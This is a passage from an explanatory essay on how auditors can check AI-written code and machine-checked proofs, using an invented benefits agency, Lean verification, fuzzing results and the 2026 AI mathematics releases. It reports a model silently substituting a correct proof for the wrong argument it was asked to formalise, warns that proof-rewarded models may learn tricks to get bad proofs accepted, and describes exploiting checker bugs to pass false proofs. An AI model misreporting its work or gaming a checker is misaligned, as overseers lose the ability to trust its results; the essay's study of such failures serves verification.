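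A second reply is that AI can supply the missing explanations. It can describe what each part of the program does, keep the documentation up to date and answer questions at any hour. Naur held that it is strictly impossible to recover a program's theory from documentation alone, but that programmers could acquire it from people who had it. A model that answers follow-up questions is more like a colleague than a manual. With such a model, the second group of compiler programmers might well have learned that the facility they needed already existed.

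The danger is that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. Claude's wrong diagnosis of the Vendetect crash seemed plausible even to the engineer who had written the function, and an auditor who has never seen the code is even less likely to notice such an error. Suppose the function that adds up income is named "income excluding lodgers" but includes lodgers' rent. A model that summarises the function from its name will describe what the code should do, and the summary will hide the defect.

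Explanations are safest when checking them takes the auditor less time than doing the work herself. Suppose the regulation has 400 clauses, and an AI identifies about 250 lines of code that apply each one. The auditor can read those 100,000 lines in 250 to 500 hours, a fifth of the time she would need to read the whole program. If the AI finds no code for a clause, she can check this by submitting a test claim that depends on that clause.

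This leaves 400,000 lines that supposedly implement nothing in the regulation, and an unauthorised rule could be among them. She might divide them into 8,000 blocks of 50 lines and read 300 blocks at random, which takes 38 to 75 hours. If she finds no hidden rule, she can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the blocks contain one. That could still be as many as 80 blocks, and a rule in just one of them could cause thousands of people to be refused.

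The agency could reduce how much auditors have to read by controlling how the AI writes code. Bainbridge observed that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods that the person can follow, even if others are more efficient. The agency might require code that mirrors the regulation clause by clause and, wherever the regulation leaves a choice open, a note recording the request that led to the choice made. Such a program would probably be longer and slower, but an auditor could find the lodger rule without an AI guide.

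The agency could also measure how well its auditors read by having someone plant 50 defects in a copy of the program for them to find. If they found 30, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The agency could learn whether AI explanations help by giving them to half of the auditors, chosen at random. The planted defects should include missing exceptions and functions whose names misdescribe them, because a fluent summary is most likely to conceal those.

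## Auditing by machine-checked proof

An auditor could skip most of the invented benefits system's 500,000 lines if its supplier gave her a specification of what the system must do and a formal proof that the code does it. A *formal proof* is a proof in a language that a program can check step by step. The auditor would read the specification, which can be much shorter than the code, and leave the proof to the checking program. (All the agency's figures here are invented.)

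### A sorting function and its specification

Suppose AI has written a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the auditor specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the next. A function that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. The auditor should also have required that each number appear as often in the output as in the input. If she required only that both lists contain the same numbers, the function could still turn 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2.

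The corrected specification is two lines long, whether the function is ten lines long or a thousand. One way to sort is to go through the input and insert each number into a new list, just before the first larger number or at the end if there is none. A proof that this works can start from the new list being empty, and therefore in order. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is still in order afterwards and contains one more number. It is therefore in order after any number of insertions, and at the end it contains exactly the numbers in the input. This holds for every possible input, whereas a test checks only one.

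To make the argument formal, someone has to write it in a language such as Lean, which people use for both programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography, which anyone can check quickly. Similarly, it takes a while to factor 8,051 but only a moment to multiply 83 by 97. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) concludes that once the statement is correct, it matters to readers that a proof exists, but hardly what is in it.

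At 20 lines for each of the 400 clauses, a formal specification of the agency's regulation would be 8,000 lines long. Even at 50 lines an hour, an auditor could read it in 160 hours, compared with at least 1,250 for the code. When AI rewrites 25,000 lines in a week, it has to supply a new proof, but the auditor has nothing new to read unless the regulation has changed. The proof would cover claimants born on 29 February even if nobody thought to test for them. If the specification fixes the exact award for every possible claim, no unauthorised rule in the unread code can change an award.

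### De Moura's argument and the lean-zip project

Few programmers have written machine-checked proofs of their code because the proofs take too much work. According to ImperialViolet, the engineers of seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks that AI has removed this obstacle. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (February 2026), he argues that AI produces code faster than people can review it. More testing will not close the gap, he says, because a program can pass any fixed set of tests and still be wrong. His example is an encryption library whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. The library passes every test but leaks the key to anyone who can time it precisely, whereas an attempt to prove that its running time is constant would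 fail. If AI writes the proofs as well as the code, nobody has to trust the AI, because the kernel that checks the proofs is only a few thousand lines long. De Moura adds that the company supplying the AI should not also supply the checker.

Writing the specification can be hard too, and de Moura suggests a shortcut. People and AI together write a slow program that is obviously correct, then AI writes a fast one and proves that the two always agree. The agency decides roughly one claim every 30 seconds, so it could probably just run the slow program, which auditors could read. The shortcut is more useful where speed matters, as in file compression.

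De Moura's main evidence is lean-zip, which his colleague Kim Morrison produced by having Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. Work on a faster version, with a proof that it matches the first, was still under way when de Moura wrote. He has an obvious interest in Lean's success. According to Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, he is a vice president at Amazon's cloud business and chief architect of the non-profit organisation that develops Lean.

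Its main theorem is that for any data *d* of less than 1,024³ bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level *l*,

decompress(compress(*d*, *l*)) = *d*.

Compressing data and then decompressing it therefore always gives the original back. A month later, de Moura (2026) said in a lecture, *Lean*, that Claude had proved the code correct "for every possible input", a claim that left out the one-gigabyte limit. By June, a presentation from Lean showed a version that lets users set the limit.

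The theorem has more important omissions than the size limit. It doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original, so it would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged. It also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed data, and it doesn't rule out a crash on a damaged file that lean-zip did not create. The project has other theorems, and zlib's tests cover some of these gaps. But someone who hears that lean-zip is "proved correct" and never reads the theorem could easily assume that it rules out all these problems, just as the auditor assumed that her sorting function would keep the numbers.

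De Moura concedes that zlib is simpler than a database and has an unusually clear published standard. ImperialViolet tried something similar with a newer compression format. Several AI models proved four properties of one function in about 20 minutes each, although they had to change the code to make the proof easier. The program was a toy that ran ten times slower than the standard one, and ImperialViolet warned that the effort might scale poorly to larger systems. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, describes several start-ups that want AI to verify ordinary software despite that risk, and points out that someone must first specify how the software should behave.

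### Testing programs that come with proofs

Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip in April 2026 by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it fails. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me, he removed the theorems and documentation before giving the job to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not give up when it learned that the code came with proofs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs.

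The fuzzers found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but they found two other problems. One was in the part that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. It crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several billion gigabytes, because it tried to reserve that much memory.

The more serious problem was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes. The sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so if *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program can then write far more than 23 bytes into that space, a buffer overflow of the kind that attackers use to take over computers. The fault affected every version of Lean up to that time.

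Neither problem contradicts the theorem. But the clean result for the rest of the code is weaker evidence that proof prevents errors than it looks. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory faults, while the main theorem is about getting the data back. Lean prevents most memory faults even in programs without proofs, much as Rust does for Bun, and the archive code that had no proofs had no memory faults of its own.

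An older experiment, described by Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues in 2011, tested proof more directly. They used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made an error. They found more than 325 bugs in ordinary compilers, many of them in the stages that rearrange code to make it faster. They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve a program's meaning. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translation in the proved stages. The bugs they found in CompCert were in its unproved early stages and in its description of one processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

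Csmith checked for wrong translations, the kind of error CompCert's proofs rule out, and the other compilers provided a baseline. This test is therefore the best evidence here that proof reduces errors. Regehr (2026) himself saw the resemblance between the two experiments when he read about lean-zip.

### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a checked proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people take it to mean. For a proof about the benefits system, it has at least six parts.

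| Part | What has to be right | How it could fail at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It requires everything that the regulation requires | It omits the exemption for disabled claimants |
| Axioms | The statements assumed without proof are true | The AI assumes a fact that it could not prove |
| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false step through |
| Compiler and runtime | The running program does what the proved code does | A very large number wraps round to a small one |
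| Hardware | The processor and memory work correctly | One flipped bit turns £411 into £155 |
| Environment | The world matches the proof's assumptions | The tax office sends monthly earnings where the program expects weekly ones |

*Automation and Validation* judges that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a faulty proof checker. It describes drone collision-avoidance software that was formally verified to work if both aircraft flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same height. The proof was presumably valid, but real drones never meet those conditions.

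An error in the axioms can be worse, because any statement can be proved from axioms that contradict each other. Suppose some statement P is both true and false. Then "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true, because P is true. But P is also false, so Fermat's Last Theorem must be true. Trail of Bits used this trick in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, soon after Anthropic announced a genuine formal proof of the theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

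The false proof used Lean's function for cutting a piece out of a text. When the requested piece starts far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition correctly gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof run compiled code to speed up a calculation and accept the result as an axiom, so Trail of Bits could prove both that the piece was empty and that it was not. The kernel worked correctly, but it had received a false axiom, which appeared in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

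The kernel has had bugs too. The Lean Language Reference's release notes from 22 and 28 July, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), each describe a bug that let a malicious program get any statement accepted. Ramana Kumar had used the later bug, with AI's help, to produce a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. The disproof also passed a second checker, nanoda, which another programmer had written independently. According to extracts from de Moura's account, which skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs, and the disproof exploited both. Nanoda's developer had fixed its bug a week earlier, so only people with an old copy were exposed.

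De Moura takes this as support for independent checkers, since the false proof needed two different bugs. That is fair, but it assumes the bugs are hard to find, and Kumar had a model helping him. If each checker accepts one in a million false proofs, multiplying those figures doesn't give the chance that both will accept a false proof when an AI is searching for one that they do. Some checkers are also not independent. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had adapted that part of the code. It was built so that people could prove things about the checker itself, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that this work had already exposed one other bug of this kind.

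### Compilers and Ken Thompson's trick

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped to create the Unix operating system, showed why reading source code, or proving it correct, may not be enough. He described a C compiler that secretly added a password of his own when it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete both changes from the source code, and every compiler built from it with the old compiler would still contain them.

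An auditor who has proved that a benefits system's source code is correct could still be deceived by a compromised compiler. To check for this, she can compile the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If compilation is repeatable, the second result should match the suspect compiler exactly, and any difference needs explaining.

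She could also ask for a proof about the machine instructions themselves, so that she wouldn't have to trust the compiler. Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem have tried this, according to the Ukrainian press report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (РБК-Украина). Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 functions in 123 open-source libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, another proof checker, accepted the proofs. The work also uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs, including one that appears only after about 64 megabytes of input. But the proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux. They also rule out only crashes, so a program that passes could still refuse claimants it should accept.

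Attempting a proof may be worthwhile just for the bugs it finds. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from the exercise. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the code is correct, because the model may have misdescribed what the code is supposed to do.

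### How to audit a formal proof

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they were malicious. Even without any intent to deceive, a model rewarded in training for proofs that Lean accepts may have learned tricks that get bad proofs accepted.

The auditor should begin by reading the theorem and every definition it depends on. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, shows why with seven small Lean files. Five seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and another that 1 is a prime number. Three of these six false results passed every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel. They passed because their files had changed what the words or symbols meant, which only a person who read the definitions would notice.

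Definitions can also be wrong by accident. Suppose the agency's theorem is that the income limit never applies to a disabled claimant, and the specification defines a disabled claimant as one with a type of certificate that doctors stopped issuing in 2019. The theorem is then true only because no new claimant fits the definition. The auditor can guard against this by asking for an example of a claimant who meets every condition. She can also write a few deliberately bad programs, such as one that refuses everybody, and check that the specification rules them out, a test that would have exposed the sorting function that returns an empty list.

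Next she should build the project and make sure the build includes the file with the main theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists this as a separate check because Lean never examines a file left out of the build. Then she should print the theorem's axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and any other needs an explanation. The list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing step and Lean records it as an axiom.

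Finally, she should write the theorem in a file of her own and give it, along with the supplier's proof, to a tool called comparator. It builds the proof in an isolated environment so malicious code cannot interfere with the check. It then confirms that the supplier proved her theorem and not a similar one, and can replay the proof in both Lean's kernel and nanoda. After the events of July 2026, she should use the latest version of each.

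The checks on the axioms and the kernels take little skill and could run automatically every week. Reading the definitions requires someone who knows both Lean and benefits law, and there can't be many such people. The agency could pair a lawyer with a Lean programmer, or have AI explain the definitions in plain language and test its explanations on sample claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly treats AI-generated Lean code as important evidence, but only after some tests.

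### The dispute over proving programs, 1979 to 1988

Long before AI could write proofs, computer scientists argued about whether proofs of programs were worth having. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians need more than a written proof to believe a theorem. They come to believe it as colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would do this for proofs of programs, which are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED", and thought he would have little reason to feel reassured. They also doubted that success with small algorithms would carry over to real systems, whose specifications are long and keep changing.

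Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, dismissed the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". A more useful reply is that a machine can check a proof reliably however dull it is. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read such proofs. A typical one in Anthropic's project is about 600,000 lines long. But people can apply the social process to the checker instead. Thousands of people use Lean's kernel, and outsiders found both of the July bugs. The specification gets no such attention unless somebody arranges it. The agency would have to pay people to debate its definition of income, although mathematicians will discuss the definition of a prime number unpaid.

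The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that proofs apply to abstract things such as algorithms, whereas a running program is a physical process, so only observation can show that it works. In a joint letter, ten computer scientists called the article ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. Defenders of verification replied that their proofs were about a model of the machine, as an engineer's calculations are about a model of a bridge, and that they had never claimed to prove anything about physical machines.

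Fetzer's point is correct, and the trusted base is essentially a list of the things it applies to. But his point doesn't show that proofs are useless, because people can measure how often the trusted base fails. Yang and colleagues did so for CompCert. They found faults in the unproved parts and in the model of the processor, where Fetzer would have expected them, but far fewer than in compilers without proofs.

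### Decisions that resist specification

The regulation might entitle an unemployed claimant to payment only while she is "available for work". Suppose one claimant has to collect her child from school at three o'clock, and another would accept a job in town but not one ninety minutes away by bus. A caseworker has to judge whether these limits are reasonable, given each claimant's circumstances and the jobs in the area.

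The agency could specify that a claimant is available if she can start within 48 hours and work 35 hours a week. Code can apply that rule, and AI could prove that the code applies it correctly. But the rule is new, and it would refuse the mother even if there were plenty of school-hours jobs nearby. Someone with legal authority should decide whether to adopt it. De Moura acknowledges that specifications contain values as well as logic, and argues that writing them formally at least makes the choice explicit. That is better than a threshold hidden in code, if the agency publishes the specification and claimants' advisers can understand it.

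Other conditions are just as hard to specify, such as whether a claimant had "good cause" for missing an appointment or is "living together" with a lodger as a couple. Age limits, savings limits and waiting periods are much easier. AI could translate the whole regulation into Lean, but it would have to settle every ambiguity to do so. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that no algorithm can do this reliably even for mathematical prose, which is more precise than most regulations. A court may also reinterpret a phrase, and the proof would then be valid for a meaning that no longer has legal force.

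The agency can instead treat the judgement as an input. A caseworker or an AI model records whether the claimant is available, and the proof covers what the system does with that answer. The proof could also cover procedure, for example by guaranteeing that the system never refuses anyone as unavailable before a person has recorded a reason. The proof cannot show that the reason is good. If 7,000 of the machine's 10,000 errors a year are errors of judgement, proving everything else correct would remove at most the other 3,000 and lower the error rate from 1% to 0.7%. Experienced staff would still have to read claimants' files to find the remaining errors.

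## The machine-written mathematics of 2026 as a test of auditing

Between August and November 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs much faster than experts could read them, and mathematicians had to decide what to believe on other grounds. Yet if people can audit machine-written work anywhere, they should be able to do it in mathematics. A theorem is a precise claim, with no phrases like "available for work" to interpret. A program can check a formal proof of it, and experts have long practice in finding errors in one another's arguments.

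### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is larger than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993. As Anthropic recounts, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a question from one of them exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it and published the 129-page proof in 1995.

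Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that follows a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem. Before an agent tried to prove an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and caught several false ones.

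Even at 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 16 years of 40-hour weeks to read the proof. But nobody has to read it to believe the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, and so did the independent checker nanoda. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick behind Trail of Bits's false proof of the same theorem, because that trick needed an extra axiom. The comparator tool confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. The company reported these results itself, but it has published the proof, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks.

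Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who started a project in 2024 to formalise the theorem by more traditional means, reviewed the result. He agreed that it proves the theorem with no assumptions beyond the axioms of mathematics. He can't have read 13 million lines in the time available, so his confidence must rest largely on the same checks.

This was an easy case for two reasons. Mathematicians had accepted Wiles's proof for three decades, so the theorem was almost certainly true whatever the agents wrote. The statement also involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, so almost anyone who knows Lean can confirm that it matches Fermat's claim. The project added little to the evidence for the theorem, but it showed that people can check a proof far too long for them to read.

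It was harder to tell which proof the agents had written. One step relies on work by Barry Mazur. On the sixth day, after a remark from a human reviewer, Claude reread the finished statements and worked out that the agents had followed an argument Mazur published in 1977. Claude believed that people usually cite a different one, from 1978. The theorem was proved either way, but someone describing the proof from general knowledge of the subject could easily have described the wrong argument.

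### The Navier–Stokes proof and its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The official problem, one of seven with a $1 million prize each, has four versions. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed to settle versions C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents running an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

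*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't address a fluid with no outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says it will not claim the prize and denies accusations that it drew on the unpublished work of two mathematicians.

Auditors could compare the Lean theorem with the official problem's exact statement, which OpenAI had not written. But OpenAI also published a paper, and mathematicians will learn from that rather than from the code. In October Bastounis and colleagues concluded that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's argument.

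They show how such a mismatch can arise with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who heard only that Lean had verified the proof would conclude that the wrong argument was right. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean will accept can succeed by repairing or replacing the argument instead of translating it.

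Bastounis and colleagues work through two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes material. The first is in a lemma that bounds the first *m* derivatives of one function using the derivatives of another. The paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the second function, but the Lean code uses *m* + 5. The paper's *m* + 4 is enough because the second function can be written as a sum of waves of frequency *k*. If its first *m* + 4 derivatives are bounded, each wave has a size of at most about |*k*|^−(*m* + 4). Getting from the second function to the first can multiply that size by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives by up to |*k*|^*m*, which leaves |*k*|^−3. In two dimensions, roughly *r* waves have frequency near *r*, so the total is at most about the sum of *r* × *r*^−3 = *r*^−2 over all *r*, which is finite. The Lean proof relies on an auxiliary result that uses |*k*|^−4, so it needs one more derivative.

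The paper's sharper claim therefore looks sound, and this mismatch is probably harmless. The second mismatch is harder to dismiss, and concerns a bound on an integral involving the fluid's pressure, a step in showing that two solutions must be the same. The Lean code uses a different method to prove a different bound, which contains a quantity that the paper's does not. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare. The paper also relies at this point on a published theorem that the Lean proof does not use, so Lean has not checked that the paper used the theorem correctly.

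They explicitly do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If that is right, the theorem is proved, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review. A mathematician who uses the pressure bound in another problem would be relying on something that Lean never verified.

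When the researchers pointed GPT-6 Astra to each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in a little over three minutes, although OpenAI had used the same model to write the Lean code. Confirming the answers by hand was slow, which is partly why nobody knows how many other mismatches there are.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, mostly written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that most results followed one fixed procedure and took computing power equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Checking all the manuscripts would take nearly 29,000 hours if a specialist needed 40 hours for each, which is optimistic for research mathematics.

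Formal proofs reduce that work for only some of the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, had given the number as 300 in the week of the release, in an article republished by the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2026). Since 300 is about 42% of 722, either OpenAI had added few formal proofs in seven weeks or the November article repeated an early count. In both cases, the main results of about 420 manuscripts rest on arguments in ordinary language.

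The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), one contained a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims and in one only to update a citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's November article credits outside experts, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If OpenAI found the error itself, the withdrawals are very little evidence of how well outsiders are checking the rest.

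Experts who tried to read the manuscripts had mixed impressions. Buzzard looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof, a much smaller share than in the release as a whole. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that the ones he read were better at citing other people's work. A senior colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". These reactions don't establish whether any of the proofs are correct, but a reader who can't follow a proof is unlikely to find its errors.

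### Why three withdrawals are not an error rate

Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn. That would be an excellent record for research mathematics if someone had checked every manuscript from beginning to end, but nobody knows how many have been checked that way. If experts had fully checked a random 50 of the 420 manuscripts without formal proofs and found three that were wrong, the estimated error rate for the 420 would be 6%, or about 25 wrong manuscripts. If they had checked all 420 and found only those three, it would be 0.7%.

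It is also unclear what to count as an error. All three withdrawals come from one wrong sign, so counting only original mistakes would give one. Including every revised manuscript would bring the count to 17, although some of the revisions were trivial.

The manuscripts are also not a fair sample of the model's work. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The 372 problems are about 9% of that total. The other 91% are not necessarily errors, since the model may have given no solution rather than a wrong one. But if it produced several hundred wrong proofs that OpenAI noticed and discarded, its error rate is much higher than that of the published set. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model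 failed to solve. Researchers would also need to know which of those failures it had presented as proofs.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. To estimate how many, OpenAI could pay specialists to check 100 manuscripts drawn at random from those without formal proofs. If they found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3%, or at most about a dozen manuscripts in all. If two specialists spent a week on each manuscript, the check would take 200 weeks of expert time, a small expense for a company that can run 10,000 agents at once.

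Having AI formalise the sample would be cheaper, but an AI might correct an error without flagging it while writing the Lean proof, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial. The manuscript would then count as correct although its argument was wrong. Anyone measuring errors this way would have to record every point where the formal proof differs from the written one.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Those solutions could have passed every check in Lean,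 but it took someone who knew the website to see that the announcement was wrong.

### Yang–Mills and the committee of physicists

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians have not established that the theory is free of contradictions. One of the seven prize problems asks for a proof that it is, and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI said that a model had proved the first part. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of these releases, quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. The model had produced its written proof on 9 September, but OpenAI held back the news to wait for a Lean version, which was ready on 16 October, because the work was long and complex.

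Even then OpenAI didn't publish the 1,147-page proof, but gave it to five physicists led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they had checked whether the code corresponds to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

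This is a sensible way to audit a proof that nobody can read, and the physicists were candid about what they had done. But it works only if the formal statement is the right one, and Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it isn't. He says OpenAI has used a compactness argument to prove only that a sequence of approximations to the theory has some limit. Such arguments establish little about the limit itself. For example, an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 must cluster around at least one number, but this doesn't identify the number. The official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, specifically excludes this kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes properties of the limit.

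If Woit has described the theorem correctly, the official text supports him. On the other side, Jaffe is one of the five physicists, and Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone", though a milestone need not meet the terms of the prize. Lean cannot settle the dispute, because both sides can accept every line of the proof and still disagree about what must be proved to win the prize. Few people know enough about the subject to judge that.

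The physicists published the 1,147 pages about a month after the announcement. The advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study had called for immediate release, and *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the physicists were responding to the controversy. They said they had delayed because they had a responsibility to check the claim before distributing it. That defense is weaker because OpenAI had already announced the result, so for a month the public could read the claim while experts could not examine the written argument for it. When the Lean code came out, by contrast, other groups began within hours to use AI agents to derive readable accounts from it.

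Woit says the physicists' assessments of OpenAI's further claims, which concern theories closer to the real world, are still very incomplete. OpenAI described one of these results as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Woit objects that the result has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model.

### How mathematicians responded, and OpenAI's reasons

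Many mathematicians now treat a formal proof as good evidence that a theorem is true, even before they understand why. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that goes beyond a 2016 theorem of his. He presumes the proof is correct because a Lean version reportedly exists, but expects to need some time to digest it.

Buzzard hopes that automatic formalisation will root out errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. But he told a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October that the AI companies are doing only one part of the job. Anthropic's position is close to his. It doesn't think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand, but says formal proofs may be the only feasible way for mathematicians to keep up with AI.

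In October 2025, before any of these proofs appeared, Terence Tao said the most immediate use of AI was to speed up tedious work such as literature searches, with human experts reviewing and classifying the results. The 722 manuscripts have made the need for expert review more pressing.

Other responses concern how the companies publish. More than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians that criticised OpenAI for rushing to announce the Navier–Stokes result without writing it up properly or citing earlier work. After that dispute, mathematicians set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study. In late September it recommended that companies be more open about the models they use. OpenAI consulted the group about the 722 manuscripts, but the group has not endorsed the findings. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that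 OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with the company, calling the release a demonstration of power rather than scholarship.

OpenAI says it published the Navier–Stokes proof to inform the world about the pace of AI progress, and the 722 manuscripts to enable further progress in mathematics. It calls the manuscripts raw research data, warns that those without formal proofs may contain errors, and promises to keep earlier versions public when it makes corrections. It will also pay for workshops on understanding the results. The company has a commercial interest in impressive announcements, but early publication is defensible because outsiders can't find errors in work they haven't seen. The Yang–Mills episode suggests that withholding the work is worse. Under Townsend's proposal, OpenAI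 would have released the 300 verified results as theorems and the rest as conjectures with suggested proofs, which would have kept most of the benefit of early publication.

### What carries over to the benefits agency

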